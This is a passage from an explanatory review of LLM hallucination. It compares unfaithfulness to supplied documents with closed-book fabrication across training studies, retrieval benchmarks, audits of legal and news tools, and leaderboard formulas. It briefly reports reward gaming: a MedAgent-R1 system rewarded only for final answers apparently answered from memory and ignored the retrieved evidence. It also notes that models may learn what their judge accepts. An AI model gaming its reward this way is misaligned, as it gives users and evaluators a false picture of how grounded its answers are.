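Both failures became much rarer. When the models answered from documents, part of the improvement came from shorter answers, but the share of claims that were unsupported also fell by more than half. The same judge scored the training answers and the document test, so the models may have partly learned what that judge accepts. Wang and colleagues trained on both tasks together, so their result shows that one training run can reduce both failures but leaves open whether reducing one reduces the other. Training on each task separately, and testing each resulting model on both, would help answer that.

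In one of the study's comparisons, the two failures moved in opposite directions. When the judge also checked every claim in the model's reasoning, the model became more faithful to documents but less accurate on LongFact, a closed-book test with long answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge may have treated tentative steps as final claims.

The models also learned to recognize maths problems with no valid answer. Qwen3-4B declined 5.5% of them before training and 74.2% after. Such problems somewhat resemble questions about an insufficient source, but the training data included problems of the same kind. Ridder and colleagues' joint training with a detector also reduced answers from insufficient sources, but the model had seen such sources in training. Neither experiment shows that learning to abstain on closed-book questions helps when a document lacks the answer.

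Abstention learned on closed-book questions may not carry over to documents. In another run, Wang and colleagues included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions in only half of the training prompts. When they tested the model without the instruction, it never abstained on an unanswerable question, so abstention didn't carry over even to the same kind of question.

### Rewards for right answers, and reasoning

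Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compares models trained this way, or on long examples of reasoning, with counterparts that weren't. For example, it pairs DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The reasoning models hallucinated far more on TruthfulQA, HaluEval and HalluQA. However, these benchmarks don't give separate rates for the two failures, and the paired models may differ in other ways.

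Two experiments tested the same reward with a source available. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) finds that rewarding only the final answer makes small models' reasoning less faithful to the supplied text, even when the answer is correct. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a medical system that retrieves evidence became steadily more accurate and less faithful during such training. When the researchers replaced the retrieved evidence with irrelevant text, the system's accuracy fell by only 5 points, compared with 17 for a version also rewarded for faithfulness. The system rewarded only for final answers was apparently answering from memory and got credit whenever its memory was right.

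Rewarding faithfulness improved the medical system's use of evidence with almost no loss of correctness (4.35 compared with 4.38 on the same scale). In the study of small models, rewarding faithful steps improved results on questions with supplied text and also appeared to help on factuality benchmarks. This result comes closest to showing that grounded training transfers to factual accuracy. According to the study, broader tests are needed, and larger models may behave differently.

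### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Training can also teach a model to fabricate. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a model on closed-book questions and varied how many of the answers it already knew. It learned the unfamiliar facts slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about things it had known before. One explanation is that it learned to give answers its existing knowledge did not support. The researchers did not test the model with documents.

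The closest grounded counterpart to training on unfamiliar facts is training on summaries with details that the article lacks, as in Maynez and colleagues' data. In Goyal and colleagues' work, training on familiar facts made the model rely less on its source. Removing unfamiliar facts from the training data to prevent fabrication might therefore make a model less faithful to documents. Testing this would require measuring both failures after the same fine-tuning.

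### Effects side by side

In the table, "untested" means that the experiment did not measure that failure separately. Where a study reports only accuracy, the entry says so.

| Change | Grounded unfaithfulness | Closed-book fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding (Shi and colleagues) | Better | None, by construction |
| Boosting words from the source (Zhang and colleagues) | Better than rival methods when the passage agrees with memory, worse on altered passages | None, by construction |
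| Contrast with masked retrieval heads (*DeCoRe*) | Better on most tasks | Slightly better recall |
| Muting feed-forward layers (Huang and colleagues) | Better | Untested; large loss in maths |
| Pruning, questions (Jin, Clement and colleagues) | Accuracy holds up longer than recall | Worse accuracy |
| Pruning, summaries (Chrysostomou and colleagues) | Better | Untested |
| DoLa, ICD, ITI and TruthX (Bi and colleagues) | Worse on contradictions | Mixed, often better |
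| Preference training (*KnowRL*) | Untested | Worse, through less abstention |
| FactTune-FS (*KnowRL*) | Untested | Better, through more abstention |
| Rewards on both tasks (Wang and colleagues) | Better | Better |
| Joint training with a detector (Ridder and colleagues) | Better | Untested |
| Rewards for final answers only (*MedAgent-R1*) | Worse | Untested |
| Rewards for faithful steps (*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*) | Better | Possibly better |
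| Reasoning training (*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*) | Untested | Untested; worse on mixed benchmarks |
| Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts (Gekhman and colleagues) | Untested | Worse |

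## Adding a source: retrieval experiments and audits of search-based tools

Retrieval changes a model's input without changing its weights, as training would. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a search component looks for text related to the user's question, on the web or in a collection of documents, and a program adds the best matches to the input. The model then writes its answer in the usual way. Chatbots that search the web work roughly like this, as do many products that answer questions about a company's files or a library of court cases.

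Retrieval is a ready-made experiment for comparing the two failures. A good passage removes the main reason for closed-book fabrication, because the model no longer needs to recall the fact. It also makes grounded unfaithfulness possible, because the model now has a source to misuse. Almost any model that can read would make fewer errors when given the answer, so a fall in errors doesn't show that the two failures are separate. The remaining errors are more informative, and they depend on whether the passage is right, is wrong or doesn't address the question.

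### Right passages and wrong ones

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models more than 1,200 questions, first without a source and then with a document that contained the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study, and for a small Llama-3 model.

| Topic | GPT-4o, from memory | GPT-4o, with document | Llama-3, from memory | Llama-3, with document |
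|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic records | 62.8 | 92.1 | 37.7 | 52.4 |
| Drug doses | 57.8 | 86.3 | 31.7 | 59.8 |
| Places | 57.5 | 92.5 | 29.0 | 91.5 |
| Years | 54.0 | 99.0 | 16.0 | 97.5 |
| Names | 44.5 | 99.0 | 16.5 | 92.5 |
| Recent news | 8.8 | 97.1 | 7.1 | 91.2 |

The documents helped on every topic, but both models made some of their most frequent reading errors on the two topics they knew best. Llama-3 gave the right Olympic record only about half the time when the document contained it, yet it answered 91% of the news questions correctly, though it could answer almost none of them from memory. The documents may explain this, since the records came from tables full of similar numbers and a page about a drug may list several doses. A half-remembered number could also compete with the one on the page. The topics with the most errors from memory were not those with the most errors when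 a document was provided. However, six topics are too few for a firm conclusion, and accuracy again counts abstentions as misses.

Wu and colleagues then altered the answers in the documents. They multiplied doses by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with similar or absurd ones. This produced some conflicts in which the model's answer from memory was right and the passage was wrong, and others in which only the passage was right.

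| Model | Memory right, passage wrong: followed the passage | Memory wrong, passage right: kept its own answer | Memory wrong, passage right: gave neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 4.1% | 16.6% |

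The study's best-known finding is that GPT-4o dropped a correct answer to follow a wrong passage 60.8% of the time. Because the prompt told the model to use the retrieved text, this counts as neither grounded unfaithfulness nor closed-book fabrication, but developers of products that search the open web still have to guard against it.

The cases where the passage was right bear more directly on the two failures. The models rarely repeated a wrong answer from memory. Even though the test was built around conflict with memory, such answers made up less than half of the departures from a correct passage in five of the six models. More often, those models gave an answer that matched neither the passage nor what they had said without it. Some of these answers may be abstentions, and others may be a second, different guess from memory.

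For every 10-point rise in the probability a model gave its own answer, the rate at which it adopted the passage's answer fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the topic. This suggests that contradictions and fabrications concentrate on different questions. A model with little confidence in its answer is likely to be wrong from memory but also likely to accept a correction, while a confident model will do well without a source and is more likely to override one.

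Models were also less likely to adopt a passage's answer when it was implausible. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation without the reference document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg; the document gave 30 mg. When Wu and colleagues changed the document to 45 mg, the model answered 45 mg. When they changed it to 300 mg, the model went back to 20 mg, correctly rejecting the altered figure but repeating its closed-book error.

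They also tried a simple correction that ranks the model's confidence in its answers with and without the passage, each against its usual confidence in that setting, and keeps the higher-ranked answer. This shifted GPT-4o toward its memory, which cut its adoption of wrong passages by about two thirds but made it about four times as likely to keep a wrong memory when the passage was right.

These models are now several generations old, and the newer ones that Jeripity Venkata tested followed a false sentence more readily. The ClashEval rates are therefore out of date, though the link with confidence may well still hold.

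### Pages that lack the answer

A search often returns a page that is relevant but doesn't answer the question. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give an example about the 404 "Page Not Found" error. The code supposedly comes from the number of a room that housed a database of error messages, and the question is which laboratory the room was in. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, while one that explains mistyped addresses and deleted pages is relevant but doesn't help.

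The example illustrates a definition from *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). A question has sufficient context if some answer is plausible given the information in that context. The answer need not be true, so the CERN passage would be sufficient even if the story about the room were a myth. The definition excludes passages that leave the question open. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but it does if the passage adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

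People labelled 115 pairs of questions and passages by this standard, without seeing the right answers or any model's response. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 93% of their labels, so Joren and colleagues used it to label three larger sets of questions. The table uses the human labels, which classed 63 passages as sufficient and 52 as insufficient.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong |
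|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the fewest wrong answers when the passage was sufficient (two out of 63) and nearly the most when it wasn't (19 out of 52). GPT-4o gave eight in each group. With five models and so few questions, the ranking could easily change, but Claude's results are hard to explain by a single tendency to misuse sources.

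Not every wrong answer in the sufficient group is unfaithful. Joren and colleagues found cases where the passage contradicted the reference answer, so a model that followed the passage was marked wrong. In other cases, the model had all the facts but failed to combine them, for example in questions that needed arithmetic.

### Does a passage make a model more willing to guess?

Rashtchian and Juan, who worked on the study, report that adding context leads to more hallucinations. In their most striking example, Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. But the 10.2% is for a whole set of questions, while the 66.1% is only for those where the passages were insufficient. Questions for which a search doesn't find enough information are probably harder than average, which may explain some of the rise.

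The fall in abstentions is also ambiguous. On FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without passages and on 18.6% with them. Since about 77% of the FreshQA passages were sufficient to answer the question, a model behaving perfectly would also have stopped abstaining on most of the set.

Results for Mistral-7B allow a fairer comparison because both conditions cover the same questions. On Musique, whose questions require combining two to four facts, retrieval reduced wrong answers slightly, from 63.6% to 59.4%, and abstentions much more, from 29.8% to 11.8%. Among the questions the model failed to answer correctly, the share with a wrong answer instead of an abstention rose from 68% to 83%, so retrieval made the model more inclined to guess. On HotpotQA, which also requires combining facts, the same share fell from 89% to 83%,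 so the model became slightly less inclined to guess.

Joren and colleagues also tried to teach Mistral to abstain. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples with passages, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in a fifth of them. When they chose that fifth from the examples with insufficient passages, the model abstained on only 2.2% of Musique questions and answered 74.8% wrongly, which was worse than before fine-tuning. Choosing the fifth at random gave nearly the same result. The model apparently didn't learn to connect a missing answer with the instruction to decline, though results varied widely between stages of training.

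### Where the two failures meet

If a model receives the unhelpful passage about deleted pages and answers from its weights that Room 404 was at Bell Labs, the answer counts as grounded unfaithfulness. The same answer without the passage would be a closed-book fabrication.

An insufficient passage can also introduce a reading error. One of Joren and colleagues' questions asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The passage lists the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so a model has to find the name in the passage and recall the role from memory. It can choose the wrong actress, which is a reading error, or choose the right one and invent a role, which is a fabrication. Both produce a false answer from an insufficient source, and the published totals count them together.

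Comparing the wrong answers themselves would help show whether the passage caused the error. If a model names the same false role with the passage, with an unrelated passage and with no passage, the passage had little to do with the error. If it names someone or something from the passage, the passage caused the error by supplying a plausible wrong answer. Joren and colleagues sort responses only into correct, abstained and wrong, which doesn't separate these cases.

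Models also gave many correct answers when the passages were insufficient (35% to 62% on the larger sets). Some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and many probably came from what the model had learned in training. Joren and colleagues treat these answers as successes because they want a system to combine its source with that knowledge, whereas Do Rosario and colleagues counted such answers as errors.

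Joren and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence already reflects the quality of its source. They trained a simple classifier to predict wrong answers from the model's stated or estimated confidence, then added the label for sufficient or insufficient context. At the same rate of answering, the label raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points in the best case, so the models' confidence did not fully reflect that the source lacked the answer. For Gemma on Musique, however, the label did not help. If a single sense of not knowing governed both failures, and confidence measured it well, the label should not have helped in any case.

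Newer models handle missing answers better, but their results vary. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, updated August 2026) fills a model's input with long text and asks for a figure that the target document doesn't contain. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, GLM-5.1 87.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but that score isn't directly comparable because the model ran as an agent and could work through the task in steps. This is an industry test with 204 questions, and the differences between models may not hold for other documents.

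### Real references and unsupported claims

Supplying a passage by hand lets experimenters control what the model reads, but most users let the model search for itself. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compares models with and without web search on 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. A judging system then extracts individual claims, finds the references the model cited and reads them in full, including PDFs. Programming answers are not checked this way because they rarely contain citations.

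A cited claim can fail because the reference doesn't exist or has the wrong details, or because the reference is real but doesn't support the claim. In one example, a model cites the real SimpleQA paper and says that the benchmark's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper says that the answers should not change over time.

Averaged over the four subjects, search lowered the hallucination rate from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning and from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Both were frontier models when Fan and colleagues tested them, but newer ones have since replaced them. Search didn't help in every subject. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6% on legal questions, and Opus's rose from 25.7% to 29.0% on programming, though both increases are small enough to be chance.

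Fan and colleagues publish the two kinds of error separately for research questions. Their figure for unsupported content includes claims with a faulty reference, since a paper that doesn't exist can't support anything. The share that involves a sound reference can be worked out as

unsupported despite a sound reference = all hallucinated claims − claims with a faulty reference

| Model | Faulty reference | Sound reference, unsupported claim | All hallucinated claims |
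|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed about four fifths of the faulty references in both models. Invented references are among the clearest cases of closed-book fabrication, and a model with search can cite the real titles it finds instead of inventing one. Search did less to reduce claims that misrepresent a real reference. For GPT-5.2, these were almost the same share of all claims with search as without it.

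With search, far more of GPT-5.2's references were real, so there were more of them to misrepresent. But among claims with a sound reference, the share that the reference didn't support fell from 66% to 49%. For Opus, it fell from 74% to 24%.

The same label also covers different failures in the two conditions. Without search, a model that attributes a finding to a real paper is recalling both the paper and the finding, so a mistake is a closed-book fabrication. With search, the model may have misread the text, which is grounded unfaithfulness, or it may have seen only a title and a short extract and filled in the rest. Fan and colleagues favour the last explanation for many of the research questions, because the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found. The judge could open them, so it checked claims against text that the models may never have seen. They also report that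 Opus cited more encyclopedia pages and GPT-5.2 more research papers. The gap between the two models may therefore be due more to where they searched than to how well they read.

The judge is also less reliable at deciding whether a reference supports a claim than whether the reference is sound. It agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on support and 97.0% on soundness. The two annotators agreed with each other on support 92.5% of the time. The rates of unsupported claims may therefore be somewhat off, but the judge's errors could hardly explain a rate of 46%.

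### When a fabrication becomes part of the input

In a conversation, a model's earlier answers become part of its input, which makes source and memory harder to separate. In the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates tended to rise from turn to turn. In programming they tended to fall, which Fan and colleagues attribute to follow-up questions becoming narrower. Between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in a model's first answer appeared again later. If a model invents a court case in its first answer, the original error comes from memory, but repeating it in the second is closer to copying from an unreliable document. The heads that copy from a source could presumably copy from the model's own earlier text too.

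They also ran a separate test with 350 short questions to see when models abstain. Some questions were about invented paintings and papers, and others were about real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries. Models abstained more often on the invented items and guessed more often on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves faint traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess. A relevant page that lacks the answer may also prompt a guess by supplying related information. If so, closed-book fabrication and answers from an insufficient source would have this in common, but the experiment didn't test this because it never supplied models with a page.

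Fan and colleagues are sceptical of tests that give a model a document and check whether its answer stays within it. They argue that such tests measure obedience to the instruction as much as a tendency to hallucinate. This is a reason to expect two separate failures, since a closed-book question contains no instruction to ignore what the model learned in training. But the argument applies best when the model adds true information from memory. A model that misstates a figure in the document also breaks the instruction, but nothing suggests that it set the document aside in favour of memory.

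### Legal research tools

Outside the laboratory, an auditor usually sees only the question and the finished answer. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) ran what they describe as the first preregistered test of AI legal research tools, meaning that they committed to a plan before collecting results. Companies had promoted retrieval as a way of "eliminating" or avoiding hallucinations, and one had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Magesh and Surani found that the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4 hallucinated more often, but the tools differ from it in more than their access to case law, so retrieval may not account for the whole difference.

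Their count includes both false answers and misgrounded ones, where the tool cites a source that doesn't support what it says. A misgrounded answer may still state the law correctly. If a tool gives the right filing deadline but cites a case about something else, a lawyer can safely rely on the deadline but can't safely quote the case in court. A false answer may come from memory, from a misreading, or from a faithful summary of a decision that a later court overturned. Lawyers can use the overall rate to estimate how often they will get a false or misgrounded answer, but it doesn't measure either grounded unfaithfulness or closed-book fabrication.

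Nor does it reveal whether the search or the model was at fault. If *s* is the share of questions for which the search finds a sufficient source, *u* the rate of wrong answers with such a source, and *f* the rate without one, then

overall rate of wrong answers = *s* × *u* + (1 − *s*) × *f*

Imagine two products that both give wrong answers to 40% of questions when the source is insufficient. The first finds a sufficient source for only 60% of questions but misuses just 5% of those sources. The second finds one for 95% of questions and misuses 18%. Their overall rates are

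0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 40% = 19%

0.95 × 18% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 19%

An auditor would rank the two products as equals, yet the first needs a better search or a model more willing to abstain, and the second needs a model that reads more carefully. *Sufficient Context* separates these cases for its own questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 30 of the 115 human-labelled questions incorrectly, and 21 of those had insufficient passages, so most of its errors in that set would call for better search or more abstention.

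Some newer systems try to raise *s* by searching more than once. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* gives the example of a question about the specifications of a project's server. The first search may find only the server's identification number, which the system must then use to search another database. It keeps searching until it rates the context as sufficient. This should reduce answers based on insufficient sources, but each extra page is another text the model can misread. When Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to the one with the right answer, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 92.2% for GPT-4o and from 93.9% to 84.3% for Claude Opus.

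### News assistants

The largest audit so far, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, concerns news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated it, and the BBC led it. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini and Perplexity for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

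EBU (2025) found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, which the BBC/EBU guidance describes as one that could materially mislead the user. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. These two figures add up to 51%, 6 points more than 45%, so at least 6% of answers must have had both problems. But many had only one, so either problem can occur without the other.

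The assistants' results varied widely around the overall figure. Search Engine Journal reports that 72% of Gemini's answers had sourcing issues, compared with less than 25% for each of the others. 76% of Gemini's answers had a significant issue of some kind, while no other assistant exceeded 37%. Since all of these products search the web, a gap that large suggests a problem with how Gemini attached or displayed its sources at the time. It is weak evidence about how often the underlying model invents facts.

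The sourcing and accuracy errors do not correspond to grounded unfaithfulness and fabrication, respectively. The sourcing category includes missing attributions, and an answer without a link may still report an article faithfully. The accuracy category includes outdated information, which can arise in at least two ways. An assistant might name a former minister because its search returned an old article, which makes the answer faithful to a bad source. It might also find the new minister's name in today's article but write the old one from memory, contradicting a good source. A journalist who sees only the answer would mark the same error in both cases, and would need a record of the pages each assistant retrieved to tell them apart.

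## What a single hallucination rate leaves out

Around the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6% on Vectara's leaderboard, which tests summaries of articles. Its hallucination rate was 88% on AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The two rates measure different failures and have different denominators.

### Two formulas under one name

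Vectara gives a model an article and asks for a short summary. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage, not to infer anything and not to use its own knowledge. Vectara's commercial detector, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination:

Vectara's rate = summaries the detector flags / summaries the model wrote

Vectara's hallucination rate excludes articles that a model declines to summarize. A model could therefore lower its rate by refusing the hardest articles, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarized. Because of the prompt, both true details from outside the article and sensible inferences should count against the model.

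AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula:

Artificial Analysis' rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This denominator, the narrowest of the three closed-book ones, counts only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and it is easy to misread. A newsletter article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, yet reports that Gemini 3 Pro got 54% right and had a rate of 88%. Under that definition, its correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142%. With the correct denominator, the model got 0.88 × 46% ≈ 40% of all questions wrong.

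In autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on AA-Omniscience (4%), followed by Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) and Command A+ (14%). The most accurate model was Claude Fable 5.1, which got 68% of the questions right. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, and this makes it possible to work out figures that its summary of the leaders leaves out:

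| Model | Net score | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |

The most accurate model has a high hallucination rate because it answers most of the questions it can't get right. Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4% but is not among the top three on net score, which means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

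A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Artificial Analysis once listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate in its ranking, at 1%. It presumably declined nearly every question it didn't know the answer to, which for a model that small would be most of the test.

The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 30. It answered 20 of the 50 questions it didn't get right, so its rate is 40%. If it then learns the answers to 25 of the questions it used to decline, it gets 75 right and 20 wrong, and declines 5. Its rate doubles to 20/25, or 80%, even though it gives the same number of wrong answers.

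### Models that do well on only one ranking

Claude 4.5 Sonnet had one of the three lowest hallucination rates when Artificial Analysis launched the first version of its test in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports a rate of 48%, the same as Claude 4.1 Opus. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku had a lower rate, which the announcement gives as both 26% and 28%. On the leaderboard that Vectara launched the same month, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate was above 10%, more than three times the 3.3% of the leader, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

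Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the opposite pattern. Its closed-book rate was more than three times Claude 4.5 Haiku's, but it does well with documents. Its hallucination rate on FaithJudge, another Vectara benchmark, was 6.65%, the second lowest of the 12 models on the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025).

Some models' positions differ between the two rankings, but GPT-5 did badly on both. Its closed-book rate was about as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and its rate on Vectara's summaries was more than 10%. These examples show only that ranking well on one doesn't guarantee ranking well on the other.

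### Harder documents, higher rates

Vectara's old leaderboard used 1,000 articles. By August 2025, according to a copy on Ecosyste.ms' *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the leading models had rates between 0.6% and 1.1%. A difference of 0.1 percentage points was one article, so chance could easily have decided the order at the top. Vectara gave how close the scores were as one reason for replacing the dataset.

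Vectara's new dataset has 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as medicine, finance and law. Vectara classes about half of them as highly complex. Its examples include a simple news article about panic attacks and a complex manual on how the settings of 16 pins control the way a chip starts up. Hallucination rates rose sharply on the new articles. Even the new leading model had a rate of 3.3%, between 3 and 5.5 times the leading models' rates on the old articles.

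The rise isn't evidence that the models got worse, and it can't be attributed to the documents alone, because Vectara changed the prompt at the same time. Comparisons within the new dataset are easier to interpret. Rates were consistently higher on complex articles than on simple ones, and they generally rose with article length. Longer articles may have higher rates partly because they allow longer summaries, and a single unsupported claim is enough to fail a summary.

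A grounded rate therefore depends on both the model and the documents. A model that fails on 4% of simple articles and 12% of complex ones would have a rate of about 8% on Vectara's mix. A newspaper that summarizes simple articles nine times out of ten would see 4.8%, and a chip maker that summarizes only complex manuals would see 12%.

Closed-book rates depend on the questions in the same way. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, and warned that scores are not comparable with the first version. The choice of questions within that difficulty level seems to matter much less. Across 86 models, net scores on the published and private questions correlated at 0.991.

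### Do reasoning models summarize less faithfully?

Vectara's most discussed finding is that many models known for reasoning did poorly on the new articles. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had hallucination rates above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro, at 13.6%, ranked outside the top 25. Vectara had already published an article on why DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than another DeepSeek model.

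It is hard to conclude from this list that reasoning is the cause, because the models differ from the leaders in size, developer and training, and Vectara's results do not compare the same model with reasoning on and off. The instruction not to infer may also penalize reasoning models in particular. For example, if an article gives a company's revenue for two years and the summary states the percentage increase, the detector may flag the figure even if it is right.

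Length could also explain part of the gap between 3.3% and 13.6%, but probably not all of it. For that, Gemini 3 Pro would have to make more than four times as many claims per summary as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which seems unlikely when the models were told to write concise summaries no longer than a fifth of the article's length.

The best reason for doubt comes from Vectara's own FaithJudge benchmark, where the order is quite different:

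| Model | Designed to reason? | FaithJudge rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | Yes | 9.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 11.9% |
| o3-mini-high | Yes | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | No | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 16.4% |

These are only some of the models on the poster, and they are older than most on the new leaderboard, but the three with the lowest rates all reason before answering. Results on FACTS are also mixed. The reasoning models o3 and o4 mini are last on its document test, while GPT-5 is near the top. Reasoning training may well make some models less faithful, as the experiments with rewards for final answers suggest, but a leaderboard can't show that it does so in general.

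### How far to trust the judges

Vectara's researchers built FaithJudge because they found limitations in current detectors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes how FaithJudge uses a language model as a judge and gives the model examples of hallucinations that people have marked. The benchmark covers summaries, answers to questions and text written from structured data. The researchers report that the examples make the judge substantially more reliable, but people have to annotate them first.

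A model's hallucination rate can change greatly with the benchmark. OpenAI's o3-mini-high had a rate of 0.8% on Vectara's old leaderboard and 12.5% on FaithJudge. The two benchmarks use different documents and tasks as well as different judges, so the judge can't explain the whole gap. A company could advertise either figure as the model's hallucination rate.

How a judge's mistakes affect a published rate depends on two numbers, the share of bad responses it catches (*r*, its recall) and the share of good responses it wrongly flags (*f*). If the true rate is *t*, then

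measured rate = *t* × *r* + (1 − *t*) × *f*

Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a results table, lists a Vectara detector that was right every time it flagged an answer but caught only 26.9% of the answers that contained hallucinations. Such a detector would turn a true hallucination rate of 10% into a measured rate of 2.7%, so a detector that almost never raises a false alarm can still make models look far better than they are. The table doesn't specify the detector's version, so the figure can't be used to correct Vectara's leaderboard.

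Judges can also reject too many responses. GPT-5 rejected 36% of the human-checked FACTS responses, while people rejected only 21%. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 23%, close to the human rate only because its missed failures and false alarms almost cancelled out.

Such errors also shrink the measured differences between models. Averaged over the two FACTS judges, *r* is about 0.58 and *f* is about 0.22. With those values, a model with a true failure rate of 10% would get a measured rate of 26%, and one with a true rate of 30% would get 33%.

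Short closed-book answers should be easier to grade, because the grader only has to compare a name or a number with the reference, but the choice of grader still matters. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview with GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader for AA-Omniscience and chose new graders for two other tests. It described the effect as small, since most models moved by less than a point on its overall Intelligence Index. That is weak evidence that hallucination rates changed little, because the rate has a weight of only 5% in the current index. A 10-point change in a model's rate would move its index by half a point.

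Outsiders also have reason to want independent checks on both organizations. Vectara sells the detector it uses as the judge, along with a tool for correcting hallucinations, and keeps its test articles private. Artificial Analysis uses an OpenAI model to grade models from OpenAI and other companies. Private test material does have an advantage, though, because developers can't train on it.

### The same two models, different users

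Even perfect measurements would not produce one rate that suits everyone, because people use models for different things. Take two invented models:

| | Errors with a source | Errors from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3% | 40% |
| Model B | 12% | 15% |

If a share *w* of a user's requests comes with a source, the overall error rates are

A: 3*w* + 40(1 − *w*) = 40 − 37*w*

B: 12*w* + 15(1 − *w*) = 15 − 3*w*

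They are equal when 34*w* = 25, so A is better only when more than about 74% of requests come with a source.

| Requests with a source | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32.6% | 14.4% |
| 50% | 21.5% | 13.5% |
| 90% | 6.7% | 12.3% |

A law firm that mostly summarizes contracts should choose A, and a student who asks general questions should choose B. The choice also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a false statement about a contract does three times as much harm as a false answer from memory, the break-even point falls from 74% to 48%.

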